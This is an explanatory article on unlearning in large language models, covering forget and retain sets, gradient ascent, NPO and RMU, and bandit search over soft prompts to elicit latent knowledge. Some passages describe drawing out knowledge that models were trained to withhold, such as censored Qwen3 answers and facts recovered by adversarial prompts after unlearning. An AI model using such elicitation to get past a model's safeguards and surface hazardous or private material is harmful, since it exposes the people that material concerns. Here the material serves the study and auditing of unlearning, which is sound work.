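# Using bandit search over prompts to find what a language model knows before unlearning it

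## Unlearning, forget sets and knowledge a model does not show

Unlearning means changing a trained large language model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. Someone may want a company's model to stop giving out their address, or a publisher may want a novel removed. A safety team may want to remove knowledge that would help somebody build a weapon, or a tendency to write abuse.

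Someone who requests unlearning has to start by saying what the model knows, and usually they cannot. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, give the example of a person who discovers that a model can reveal some of their personal information. This person can list the details they want deleted, but cannot see which of those the model memorised or what else it memorised about them.

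One response is to get the material from the model itself. An algorithm searches for instructions that make the model produce the unwanted text, and the developer then uses that text for unlearning. *Reveal and Release* (Xie, Teng and colleagues, 2025) does this with a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options while finding out which ones give good results.

### Forget set, retain set and the usual objective

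Unlearning began as a problem about training records. A developer has trained a model on a dataset $D$ and must remove one part of it, the forget set $D_f$. The rest is the retain set $D_r$, and the ideal result is the model that training on $D_r$ alone would have given. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, calls a method "exact" only if it matches this retrained model in distribution, over all the randomness of training, so giving the same answers to a list of test questions is not enough.

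This ideal is mostly out of reach for a large language model. Retraining costs too much, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that outside auditors cannot access the proprietary training data, so they have no retrained model to compare with. Many requests also name a subject rather than training records, as in "forget this person" or "stop being toxic", and somebody has to put together examples of it. In current use, therefore, a forget set is any collection of examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set is any collection of examples of what it should keep.

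Most methods adjust the model's weights, the numbers that training has set, so as to make a weighted sum small. In a lightly simplified form of the notation that Xu and colleagues use, the sum is

$$J(\vartheta) = \lambda_f L_f(\vartheta) + \lambda_r L_r(\vartheta) + \gamma\,\Omega(\vartheta,\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\vartheta$ for the new ones. $L_r$ is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, which is high when the model gives the correct text a low probability, so keeping it small preserves what the model could do before. $L_f$ is a removal loss, and each method defines its own; in the simplest case it falls as the model gets worse at predicting the forget set. The optional term $\Omega$ penalises straying far from the original weights, and $\lambda_f$, $\lambda_r$ and $\gamma$ set how much each part counts. In short, the developer raises the loss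 on one set of examples and holds it down on the other. A developer who has no retain data must find a stand-in or drop the second term.

The simplest choice of $L_f$ is the training loss on the forget set with its sign reversed. Minimizing it is called gradient ascent, and each step makes the forget text less probable. This process has no natural stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that an example the model has already forgotten can keep changing the weights as much as before, until the model produces gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

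Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), replaces that loss with

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\vartheta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. As the new model's probability for a forget response drops far below the original's, the ratio approaches zero, the loss levels off and the example stops pulling; as the setting $\beta$ goes to zero, the method turns back into gradient ascent. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results when forgetting half of the data, where earlier methods already struggled with a tenth.

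Representation misdirection (RMU) changes a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. RMU pushes the activations of a chosen layer towards a fixed random vector on forget text and keeps them close to their original values on retain text. How well it protects the model's other capabilities therefore depends on how many of them the retain set covers.

A fourth approach, which Xie and colleagues adopt, does arithmetic on weights. The developer freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter, on the forget set, so that the adapter makes the model better at exactly what it is meant to unlearn. Lizzo and Heck (2026) explain in *Unlearning in LLMs* that negating such an adapter cancels what it contributes. The developer subtracts adapters trained on the forget set, called forget modules, and adds those trained on retain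 data, called retain modules.

All four methods take the forget set as given, with no step to check whether its examples cover what the model learned.

### Why some knowledge stays out of sight

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it knows or can do. Latent knowledge is knowledge or behaviour that a model can produce under some prompt but does not readily show under ordinary ones. This definition concerns only behaviour and is close to how researchers already define memorisation. According to Qiu and colleagues, the most common definition of memorisation covers whatever a model can reproduce under specific prompting conditions. Kim and colleagues also require consistency, so a fact counts only if the model gives it again when they sample several times.

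Under this definition, a model that consistently gives the wrong birthplace for someone "knows" that birthplace, which may seem odd. The test also does not establish which document, if any, the model learned it from. The definition still seems right for unlearning, because someone has as much reason to want a model to stop repeating a falsehood about them as to want it to stop repeating their real address.

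Sometimes a model doesn't show what it knows because nobody has asked the right question. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) is the best-known demonstration. It reports that GPT-4, asked to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDB, did so 79% of the time. When asked for the child of each parent in the resulting 1,573 pairs, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son. GPT-4's privacy training might explain some of the gap, but Llama-1 models without any such training were also much better at naming the parent. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The result still matters for audits, because a person who had asked only about Mary Lee Pfeiffer would have concluded that the model knew nothing about her family.

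Developers can also train a model to withhold knowledge. The Chinese Qwen3 models frequently refuse questions about subjects such as Falun Gong or the Tiananmen Square protests, or answer them with falsehoods. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) collected 90 such questions, choosing ones that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. One of them asks which symbols people in China use to remember the events of 4 June 1989, and correct answers include candles and the image of Tank Man. The models occasionally answer such questions correctly, which is good evidence that they kept the knowledge despite being trained not to show it. Fluent false answers hide this knowledge better than refusals, which at least alert the person asking that the model may be withholding something.

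The remaining possibility is that the model can produce the right output but hardly ever does. A language model assigns probabilities to many continuations and the software draws one of them, so the same prompt can give different answers each time. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who married whom or who wrote a given book, and drew 1,000 answers to each. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. They then added the correct answer to the candidates by hand and scored them all with a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced it.

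It is unclear whether that last group meets the behavioural definition, because Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording for each question, and another prompt might have brought the answer out. If some prompt would elicit the answer, the fact is latent knowledge and a search over prompts might find it. Otherwise, the fact may still be present in the activations, but prompting cannot identify it for a forget set.

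These causes can also occur together. Qwen3 rarely answers truthfully about Tiananmen because it was trained not to, and rewording the prompt may make truthful answers more common in this case too.

### Why forget data are hard to get

Even when everyone agrees on what a model should unlearn, someone has to supply examples of it, and for the targets people care about most, those examples are often material that should not be shared. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) note in *RWKU* that feeding private or copyrighted text to a model again in order to remove it can cause a second leak. Most developers of open models do not release their training text, so outsiders usually cannot consult it. Even with access, finding every source of a fact is hard, because the model may have learned it from many documents in a very large body of text.

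Forget sets are more expensive and more dangerous to build when they cover expert knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, spent more than $200,000 just on a few thousand multiple-choice test questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, each checked by at least two experts from different organisations. A thorough forget set on the same subject would come close to being a manual. To avoid publishing one, the team removed everything their experts flagged as sensitive, kept 122 biosecurity questions private and had lawyers review the rest under US export controls. For the forget set, they used research papers from the PubMed database and documents from GitHub as public substitutes.

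Stand-ins may not match what the model learned. Text that people have gathered on a subject can contain things the model never learned and miss things it did, and it can go out of date as developers update the model. Li and colleagues warn that unlearning with a badly specified forget distribution deletes too little or too much.

Forget data are external if they were written by people, taken from a corpus or generated by another model, and internal if the target model generated them itself. Jin and colleagues proposed using internal data before the bandit search was developed. In their method, the original model writes texts about the unlearning target, and ordinary unlearning methods are then applied to those texts. Xie and colleagues object that fixed, hand-written templates and a single pass of generation may capture only a narrow part of what the model knows, so they search over instructions.

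Internal data remove some of the obstacles, since nobody has to hand over private records or pay experts to write examples, and the text necessarily reflects something the model can produce. A file of hazardous instructions is still dangerous when a model wrote it. The approach also depends on getting the model to produce the material. If the model refuses, careless prompting would fill the forget set with refusals.

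### The benchmarks

Five test sets come up repeatedly in this research. TOFU, which Maini and colleagues released in 2024, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. Researchers first train a model on all of them and then try to remove some, so they know exactly what knowledge there was to remove. RWKU instead uses 200 famous people whom models have already learned about. It has 13,131 probes to test whether that knowledge is gone, and supplies no forget or retain text. WMDP, in its current form, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. RealToxicityPrompts contains text openings that a model continues, and researchers score the continuations for toxicity. MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) contains short programming tasks with tests that check the resulting code, so it measures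 a skill more than factual knowledge.

### The procedure in outline

Unlearning by way of a search over prompts has four steps.

1. Search for prompts. An algorithm tries candidate instructions on the target model and scores each output for how strongly it shows the target and how much it differs from the text already collected. In the version by Xie and colleagues the candidates are soft prompts, lists of numbers that take the place of words, and the bandit algorithm decides which to try next.

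2. Generate. The best instruction found goes to the model together with a stock of ordinary inputs, and the responses join the forget set. Since the new responses change what counts as different, the search then starts again.

3. Unlearn. The developer applies an unlearning method to the collected text, along with a retain set from some other source. Xie and colleagues subtract a forget module, add a retain module to repair the damage, and can repeat the pair of operations several times.

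4. Check. The developer measures how much of the target remains and how much else the model has lost. Repeating the questions from before is not enough, since a refusal does not establish removal. When Jin and colleagues tested unlearned models on famous people, fill-in-the-blank sentences and adversarial prompts drew out facts that had seemed to be gone when they asked plain questions.

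## Why the forget set should match what the model knows

When a forget set leaves out things the model learned, the model may still reveal them after unlearning. Kim and colleagues call this under-unlearning. They use "out-of-knowledge unlearning" for the opposite problem, in which the forget set includes things the model never learned, so the algorithm changes weights without removing anything and may damage other abilities. A single deletion request could cause both problems if it omits an old employer that the model can name and lists a phone number that the model never learned.

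### An experiment with deliberate gaps

To study these failures, Kim and colleagues needed a model whose knowledge they controlled. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, on the invented authors of TOFU. For 180 authors it saw all 20 question-and-answer pairs, and these pairs became the retain set. For the other 20 authors, the team used 15 pairs each and divided them equally into three groups:

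- facts the model learned and an imagined user asked to remove
- facts the model learned but the user left out of the request
- facts the user asked to remove but the model never saw

They then ran 60 steps of gradient ascent, once on the learned and requested facts alone and once with the never-learned facts added. The table shows the average probability the model assigned to the correct answers.

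| Facts tested | Before unlearning | Forget set of learned facts only | Never-learned facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but omitted | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Retain set | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

When the forget set contained only learned facts, scores on the omitted facts fell little more than scores on the retain set, which covers unrelated authors. Forgetting one fact about an author therefore did not carry over to that author's other facts. Adding never-learned facts to the forget set lowered retain-set scores much further but hardly changed scores on the requested facts. The gap between these two scores, a rough measure of targeted forgetting, shrank from 0.346 to 0.120.

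The evidence for under-unlearning is the stronger of the two. Kim and colleagues also measured how much of each reference answer reappeared in the model's answer. When the forget set held only learned facts, this score followed the same pattern, at 0.424 for requested facts, 0.631 for omitted facts and 0.640 for the retain set. But adding the never-learned facts lowered the retain score only to 0.609, so the model's written answers about the other authors were almost as good as before, even though it had become much less confident about them. Adding those facts also doubled the size of the forget set, and no run added the same number of learned facts for comparison.

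### The gradient argument

Kim and colleagues explain both results with gradients. The gradient $g_D$ of a dataset $D$ lists how fast the average loss on $D$ rises as each weight increases. Gradient ascent on a forget set $F$ moves the weights a small distance along its gradient, with $\eta$ as the learning rate:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, g_F$$

For a small step, the loss on any other dataset $D$ changes roughly in proportion to its own gradient, so a first-order Taylor expansion gives

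$$L_D(\theta') - L_D(\theta) \approx \eta\,\langle g_F, g_D\rangle$$

The inner product $\langle g_F, g_D\rangle$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, unlearning $F$ also makes the model worse on $D$. If it is near zero, that unlearning step has little effect on the model's performance on $D$.

Forgetting would spread to the omitted facts only if their gradient overlapped with the requested facts' gradient more than the retain set's gradient did. Kim and colleagues recomputed both overlaps at every step and found almost no difference between them.

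When the forget set contains equal numbers of learned facts ($L$) and never-learned facts ($N$), its gradient is the average of theirs, and the change in loss on the retain set $R$ splits into two parts:

$$\Delta L_R \approx \frac{\eta}{2}\langle g_L, g_R\rangle + \frac{\eta}{2}\langle g_N, g_R\rangle$$

In their measurements the part from never-learned facts was far larger.

As a toy example, suppose a model has two weights, where the first stores one author's details and the second supports answering questions in general. Let $g_L = (1,\,0.1)$, $g_N = (0.1,\,1)$, $g_R = (0,\,1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$. A step on learned facts alone raises their own loss by $0.1 \times (1 + 0.01) = 0.101$ and the retain loss by $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. An omitted fact stored in some third weight would behave like the retain set here, so its loss would also rise by 0.01.

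With the never-learned facts added, the averaged gradient is $(0.55,\,0.55)$. The loss on the learned facts rises by only 0.0605, while the retain loss rises by 0.055, more than five times as much as before. The real experiment began similarly. After 12 steps, the requested facts were at 0.921 without the never-learned facts and 0.983 with them.

There are two reasons to expect never-learned facts to have gradients like this. The first is that their gradients are likely to be larger. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score and converts the scores to probabilities. If the correct token has probability $p$, the loss changes with that token's score at a rate of $1-p$ in absolute value. This rate therefore starts at 0.005 for a memorised token with probability 0.995, and at 0.95 for an unfamiliar token with probability 0.05.

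The other reason is the direction of the gradient. Kim and colleagues argue that the gradient of a fact the model never learned has no memorised target and so overlaps broadly with the gradient of the retain set. The probability the model gives to an unfamiliar author's birthplace presumably comes from its grasp of grammar, the question format and where authors tend to be born. Lowering that probability would weaken the same abilities on questions about other authors. The measurements support the overlap but do not identify what the never-learned facts and the retain set have in common.

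Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, use nearly the same inner product to compare unlearning methods, and they acknowledge that it simplifies the curvature of the loss. The inner product can predict the effect of one small step but not of a whole run. This limitation does not affect the probabilities in the table, which Kim and colleagues measured directly.

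### How much depends on gradient ascent

Kim and colleagues attribute both failures to the forget set rather than the optimisation method. Their explanation is convincing for under-unlearning, since no method can act directly on an example missing from the forget set. Out-of-knowledge unlearning seems to depend more on the method.

Gradient ascent is an unusually harsh test because its objective, as *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out, has no upper limit. NPO adds a brake. Wang and colleagues show that it multiplies each example's gradient by

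$$w = \frac{2\,p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + p_0^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the example's current probability and $p_0$ its probability before unlearning. At the start $p = p_0$, so $w = 1$ for every example, whether or not the model ever knew it. The brake responds to how far an example has fallen, and a never-learned fact begins with full weight.

Wang and colleagues propose weighting each token by $p^{\alpha}$ instead. With $\alpha = 5$, one of the values they use, a token with probability 0.9 gets a weight of about 0.59 and a token with probability 0.05 gets about 0.0000003, so the method would nearly ignore unfamiliar facts. *CALIBURN* (2026) likewise gives smaller weights to tokens the model has little confidence in. When Wang and colleagues unlearned 5% of the TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B, a score for retained knowledge fell from 0.83 to 0.03 with gradient ascent, but only to 0.47 with the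 weighted version. Their tests used authors the model had learned, so the method's benefit for facts the model never learned is still a prediction.

Kim and colleagues tested NPO as well as gradient ascent in a larger comparison of three forget sets, which language models had written in different ways. In these sets, 91%, 68% and 54% of the facts were not ones the team had planted. After NPO, the retain probabilities were 0.454, 0.580 and 0.681, so a closer match went with less damage. After gradient ascent they were 0.527, 0.368 and 0.621, which doesn't fit that pattern. The sets also differed in size and wording, so this comparison isolates the effect of the match less well than the controlled one.

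Gradient ascent damaged other knowledge even when the forget set contained exactly the planted facts, reducing the retain probability from 0.989 to 0.331. With a retain term added to the objective, the probability fell only to 0.843. A retain set may therefore do more to protect other knowledge than a well-chosen forget set.

### Planted facts and facts from pretraining

A model learns TOFU facts through fine-tuning on separate questions about people who appear nowhere else. It learns real facts from many documents that mention them together, and forgetting may spread further among these facts.

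Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, found that unlearning one topic can damage knowledge of a related one. They used six different methods to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct unlearn the 1986 Challenger disaster, then asked it other questions about the space shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. Its accuracy on these questions fell from 44% to between 0% and 16%. With five of the six methods, general knowledge stayed close to its original 86%, so an overall decline cannot explain the loss in those cases.

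Some of this may be because the models learned to avoid the name itself, since most of them also failed a spelling question about the word "Challenger" after unlearning. But connections between facts seem to matter too. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scored the strength of links between facts inside a model. Before unlearning, the model recalled well-connected facts more easily. After gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model, those facts were less likely to survive than others. The correlations between connectedness and survival were weak, between -0.14 and -0.25 on average, but negative in all eight combinations of subject and model.

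The finding that forgetting does not spread is therefore probably too strong for real people and events. An incomplete forget set is still unsafe, because nobody can tell in advance which omitted facts will disappear, and the same spread removes facts that the model should keep.

### Real and ideal forget sets

So far a "fact" has meant a question with one answer, but a model can express the same fact in many ways. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, distinguish a real forget set, which contains only text that appears word for word in the training corpus $D$, from an ideal one, which adds every statement carrying the same information:

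$$D_f^{\text{ideal}} = D_f^{\text{real}} \cup \{\,x' \notin D : x' \sim x \text{ for some } x \in D_f^{\text{real}}\,\}$$

Here $x' \sim x$ means that $x'$ is equivalent to $x$, and Xu and colleagues count both paraphrases and logical consequences.

Peleg and colleagues show that unlearning can leave facts recoverable when the forget set covers too few phrasings. They tested 25 facts about the Challenger disaster. After NPO with an earlier training set, the model still revealed 16% of them when asked directly and 92% when asked reversed questions, which give the fact and ask for the event. With a training set that included reversed questions and many paraphrases, the 92% fell to zero. However, RMU still left 96% of the facts exposed to reversed questions, even with the better data.

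Logical consequences are harder to cover, because a model can work out a missing fact from others it still has. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) tested adding such supporting facts while keeping every forget set at 236 examples. This made all five unlearning methods it tried on Qwen3.5-27B more effective, by 0.033 to 0.167 on the paper's scale, but in every case the model also retained less knowledge close to the target.

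How much an omission matters also depends on the unlearning request. Xu and colleagues separate instance-level forgetting, which targets particular statements such as "Ron is 16 years old", from domain-level forgetting, which targets a whole subject such as Harry Potter or biosecurity. Nobody can list everything in a domain, but doing so may not be necessary. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) found that, given enough training, RMU worked almost as well with a random 5% of the WMDP biosecurity forget set as with all of it. But a random sample covers most parts of a subject, and a forget set that systematically misses one branch of biology could still fail on that branch.

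The ideal set also differs from what the model knows. Xu and colleagues start from the training corpus, but a model can be trained on a sentence without retaining it. Such a sentence belongs in their ideal set, yet unlearning it would be out-of-knowledge unlearning. The ideal set can also miss falsehoods that the model repeats consistently, which count as knowledge under the behavioural definition.

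Xu and colleagues nevertheless offer a theoretical reason to have the target model write its own forget set. Let $p_f$ be the distribution of text that should go and $q$ the distribution of the synthetic text that replaces it. If similar texts have similar gradients, then

$$\lVert g_q - g_{p_f}\rVert \le K\, W_1(q, p_f)$$

where $W_1$ measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other, and $K$ limits how quickly gradients change between texts. Closer synthetic text thus guarantees a tighter limit on the error in the unlearning step. That the target model writes closer text than another model would is an assumption, which they justify by its having trained on the data. They also have to assume that text to forget and text to keep are reasonably separate. The assumption about closeness looks weakest where the model knows little: their synthetic cybersecurity set was further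 from its subject than the official one, and they attribute this to the model's poor grasp of the field.

### Limits of a matching forget set

For songs and books, a forget set can contain the exact text that a model should stop reciting. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) tested such forget sets on six open models, using 50 works that each model could partly recite. The number of passages the models could complete fell by an average of 99.4% for these works, and by 86.3% for works that nobody had asked to remove.

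This does not quite test a well-matched forget set, because a work qualified if the model could complete as few as 5% of its passages, and the set then included all of that work's passages. Much of the set may therefore have been text the model had never memorised. Jha and colleagues suggest another explanation, that different works share phrases and sources. The results also depended heavily on the unlearning method. With the same forget sets, which came from a search of a training corpus, three methods removed 10.5%, 32.8% and 98.2% of the requested passages, and the most effective one also removed 83.5% of the other passages.

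Unlearning faces a more basic limit if the goal is the model that retraining would have given. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that the trained model and the forget set are sometimes not enough to determine that result. Suppose a learner stores only the smallest positive example it has seen. It stores 3 whether it is trained on 3, 5 and 9 or on 3, 8 and 9. If it is then asked to forget 3, retraining would give 5 in the first case and 8 in the second, but an unlearning algorithm that sees only the stored 3 and the request cannot tell the two cases apart. It needs some of the retained data, or a model that stored more than its task required. Developers who only want a language model to stop producing certain text have an easier job, since many different models would satisfy them.

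### From facts to behaviours

Kim and colleagues study only facts about people and other entities. It's unclear how their argument applies to a behaviour such as toxicity, because "never learned" has no obvious meaning there. A model either was trained on an invented author's birthplace or wasn't, but if it writes fluent English, it gives some probability to almost any insult, including insults that appear nowhere in its training data.

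Researchers have applied gradient ascent to behaviours anyway. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) recommends it for harmful text because it needs only examples of what the model should not write, not examples of good answers. The inner-product formula also applies to any collection of text. Unlearning a forget set full of slurs might leave veiled insults untouched if the gradients of the two overlap little, which would be the counterpart of under-unlearning. Abusive comments from a website might be so unlike what the model would write that most of their gradient concerns ordinary vocabulary and style, so unlearning them could damage ordinary writing. These guesses are reasonable, but the TOFU experiment does not test them.

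The same reasoning applies to subtracting a forget module, at least for a small step. One step of training on the forget set changes the weights by $-\eta\, g_F$. Subtracting that change gives $\theta + \eta\, g_F$, which matches gradient ascent except for the limits an adapter puts on how the weights can move. Over many steps the two methods diverge, because the adapter's gradients shrink as it learns the examples, whereas gradient ascent has no such limit. An adapter trained on unfamiliar text would still have to learn that text first, so subtracting the adapter would remove things the model never had.

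For behaviours, then, it is more workable to ask how readily the model produces something than whether it learned it. The model readily produces its own text under the prompt that elicited it, but the same text may still be very improbable under an ordinary prompt. If a search finds an unusual instruction that elicits some text, and the developer then trains on that text without the instruction, the gradients could be as large and poorly targeted as those for something the model never learned, even though the text counts as latent knowledge.

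## How a bandit algorithm searches for instructions

An algorithm cannot easily find an instruction that makes a model produce a particular kind of text. An instruction is made of separate words, so the algorithm cannot adjust it in small steps as it would a number. It cannot try every instruction either, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ strings of ten tokens. Small rewordings can also have large effects. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *InstructZero*, note that paraphrasing an instruction can make a model fail at some tasks.

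Each trial also takes a lot of work, because someone has to run the model on a set of inputs and score every output. The search gets back only one number, which doesn't show which words to change. Companies that sell access to a model usually return only text, so the search cannot calculate gradients through the model.

Methods for closed models are also useful for unlearning, even though the developer has the model's weights and could calculate gradients. The score usually depends on text that the model has sampled and another program has graded, and ordinary gradients do not pass through those steps.

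### From words to numbers

Chen and colleagues avoid editing words directly. Their method, InstructZero, varies the numbers in a soft prompt, and an open model turns the soft prompt into a readable instruction. Each trial has three steps:

1. The algorithm proposes a soft prompt.
2. Vicuna-13B, an open model, receives the soft prompt along with five solved examples of the task, and writes an instruction.
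3. ChatGPT, a closed model, follows this instruction on 20 other examples. The share of correct answers is the score.

One task was to name the stronger of two animals. An early instruction to find the most dangerous animal in the zoo scored 0.65. A later one asked which of two animals was stronger and scored 0.8, and a third scored 1.0.

Soft prompts are long. Vicuna represents each token with 5,120 numbers, and Chen and colleagues used soft prompts of three, five or ten tokens, which makes 15,360 to 51,200 numbers to choose. They therefore search over a vector $p$ of only ten numbers and multiply it by a fixed matrix $A$, whose entries they draw at random between -1 and 1:

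$$z = A\,p$$

Each entry of the soft prompt $z$ is then a different random mixture of the same ten numbers. This random projection roughly preserves relative distances, so nearby vectors in the small space give nearby soft prompts. The search can never reach most soft prompts, but Chen and colleagues argue that ten numbers are enough because the solved examples already specify the task for Vicuna.

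To choose the next vector, InstructZero uses Bayesian optimisation. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar inputs have similar scores, gives each untried vector a predicted score and an uncertainty. The algorithm then picks the vectors with the highest expected improvement,

$$u(p) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; H(p) - H_{\text{best}})\big]$$

where $H(p)$ is the unknown score of $p$ and $H_{\text{best}}$ is the best score so far. A vector with a mediocre prediction can still rank highly if it is uncertain enough, because only the chance of beating the record counts. InstructZero tries 25 vectors at a time.

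### One round of INSTINCT

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Use Your INSTINCT*, kept most of this arrangement but replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network. They argue that a Gaussian process is not flexible enough to predict the complicated effect of a soft prompt on a model's score. Their algorithm, INSTINCT, chooses prompts with NeuralUCB, a general-purpose method that Zhou, Li and Gu (2020) developed in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", an optimistic estimate of how good an option might be.

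Before the search starts, INSTINCT generates 10,000 candidate soft prompts by spreading points evenly through the small space and projecting them. It runs each prompt through Vicuna once, with the solved examples, and stores the hidden representation, which consists of the last layer's 5,120 activations at the last input token. Storing these in advance cut the average running time from 78 minutes to 29.

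Each round then goes as follows:

1. Train a small network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, to predict scores from hidden representations. The training data are all the prompts tried so far.
2. Draw 1,000 candidates at random from the list. For each, calculate the predicted score plus a weight times the uncertainty.
3. Give the candidate with the highest total to Vicuna, which writes an instruction.
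4. Have ChatGPT follow the instruction on the validation examples, and average the scores.
5. Add the hidden representation and its score to the training data.

The quantity in step 2 is

$$U_t(z) = m(x_z; w_{t-1}) + \nu\,\sigma_{t-1}(x_z)$$

Here $x_z$ is the hidden representation of soft prompt $z$, and $m(x_z; w_{t-1})$ is the score that the small network predicts for it with its latest trained weights, $w_{t-1}$. The uncertainty is $\sigma_{t-1}$, and $\nu$ sets how much it counts. Lin and colleagues used $\nu = 1$ throughout.

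The uncertainty comes from the small network's gradients:

$$\sigma_{t-1}(x_z) = \sqrt{\nabla m(x_z)^\top\, V_{t-1}^{-1}\, \nabla m(x_z)}, \qquad V_{t-1} = \lambda I + \sum_{\tau=1}^{t-1} \nabla m(x_\tau)\,\nabla m(x_\tau)^\top$$

The gradient $\nabla m(x_z)$ lists how much the prediction for $z$ changes with each weight of the small network. The matrix $V_{t-1}$ collects the gradients of all the prompts already tried, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small constant, 0.1 in these experiments, that keeps $V_{t-1}$ invertible.

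The small network has about 512,000 weights, so $V_{t-1}$ would have more than 260 billion entries. Lin and colleagues keep only its diagonal, as is common for this kind of algorithm, and the formula becomes easier to read:

$$\sigma_{t-1}(x_z)^2 \approx \sum_j \frac{\big(\partial_j m(x_z)\big)^2}{\lambda + \sum_{\tau} \big(\partial_j m(x_\tau)\big)^2}$$

where $\partial_j m$ is the gradient for weight $j$. A weight adds a lot to the uncertainty if it matters for this candidate but hardly mattered for the prompts already tried. For example, suppose the network had two weights and the search had tried one prompt, with gradient $(1, 0)$. An untried candidate with the same gradient would have an uncertainty of $\sqrt{1/1.1} \approx 0.95$, while one with gradient $(0, 1)$ would have $\sqrt{1/0.1} \approx 3.16$. The second candidate depends on a part of the network that no trial has tested.

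The weight $\nu$ decides how far the search favours uncertain candidates. Take three candidates with these predictions and uncertainties:

| Candidate | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Total at $\nu=0$ | Total at $\nu=1$ | Total at $\nu=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.02 | **0.62** | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.55 | **0.70** | 1.30 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | **1.40** |

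At weight 0 the search picks A, which has the best prediction. At weight 1 it picks B, which might be better than A, and at weight 5 it picks C, only because little is known about it. Suppose the search tries B at weight 1, and the result changes B's prediction to 0.56 and its uncertainty to 0.05. B's total falls to 0.61, so if A and C stay the same, the search picks A next, with a total of 0.64.

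Lin and colleagues tested the uncertainty bonus by setting $\nu$ to 0, which turns off exploration. Across the 16 tasks they list, exploration raised average accuracy from about 0.56 to 0.59, a smaller gain than they suggest when they write that it "dramatically" improves performance. It helped on 11 tasks and hurt on 4. Nearly half of the average gain came from one task, unscrambling words, where accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.65.

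### In what sense this is a contextual bandit

Bandit researchers call the options arms, after the levers of slot machines. In a contextual bandit, each arm has a feature vector. In the setting Zhou and colleagues describe, the algorithm sees a new set of feature vectors in every round, picks one arm and learns only that arm's reward, which may be noisy. A news website is a typical case, since its visitors and articles keep changing.

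In INSTINCT, each soft prompt is an arm, its hidden representation is the feature vector, and the validation score is the reward. The problem is contextual only in that the arms have features. No new context arrives, because the list of 10,000 candidates is fixed in advance. Randomly selecting 1,000 of them each round only saves computing time.

Those features are essential when there are far more candidates than trials. With 165 trials, an algorithm that treated each candidate separately would learn nothing about at least 9,835 of them. A network that predicts scores from features can use each trial to revise its predictions for every candidate.

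### Why many soft prompts give the same instruction

Soft prompts vary continuously, but a small change to one often shifts the probabilities Vicuna assigns to the next word too little to change the word it writes. Many soft prompts therefore produce exactly the same instruction, and testing more than one of them wastes trials.

How often this happens depends partly on the size of the numbers in the soft prompt. Lin and colleagues fill the small vector with values between 0 and 1 and the projection matrix with values between -1 and 1. If the small vector has $d'$ entries and the soft prompt has $d$, the expected squared length of the soft prompt is

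$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z\rVert^2 = d\,d'\;\mathbb{E}[A_{ij}^2]\;\mathbb{E}[p_j^2] = \frac{d\,d'}{9}$$

since both averages are 1/3. A larger $d'$ thus gives longer soft prompts, which influence Vicuna's writing more. For most tasks Lin and colleagues chose among 10, 50 and 100 dimensions. When they searched for phrases that encourage step-by-step reasoning, they needed 1,000, because smaller values produced too little variety.

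A search also needs to recognise duplicate instructions before testing them. InstructZero compares instructions by the answers they produce, but it can do this only for prompts it has already tried. According to Lin and colleagues, it compares a tried prompt with an untried one only by the distance between their soft prompts, which is a poor guide to whether the instructions match. They found that the distances were much the same whether the soft prompts gave the same instruction or different ones.

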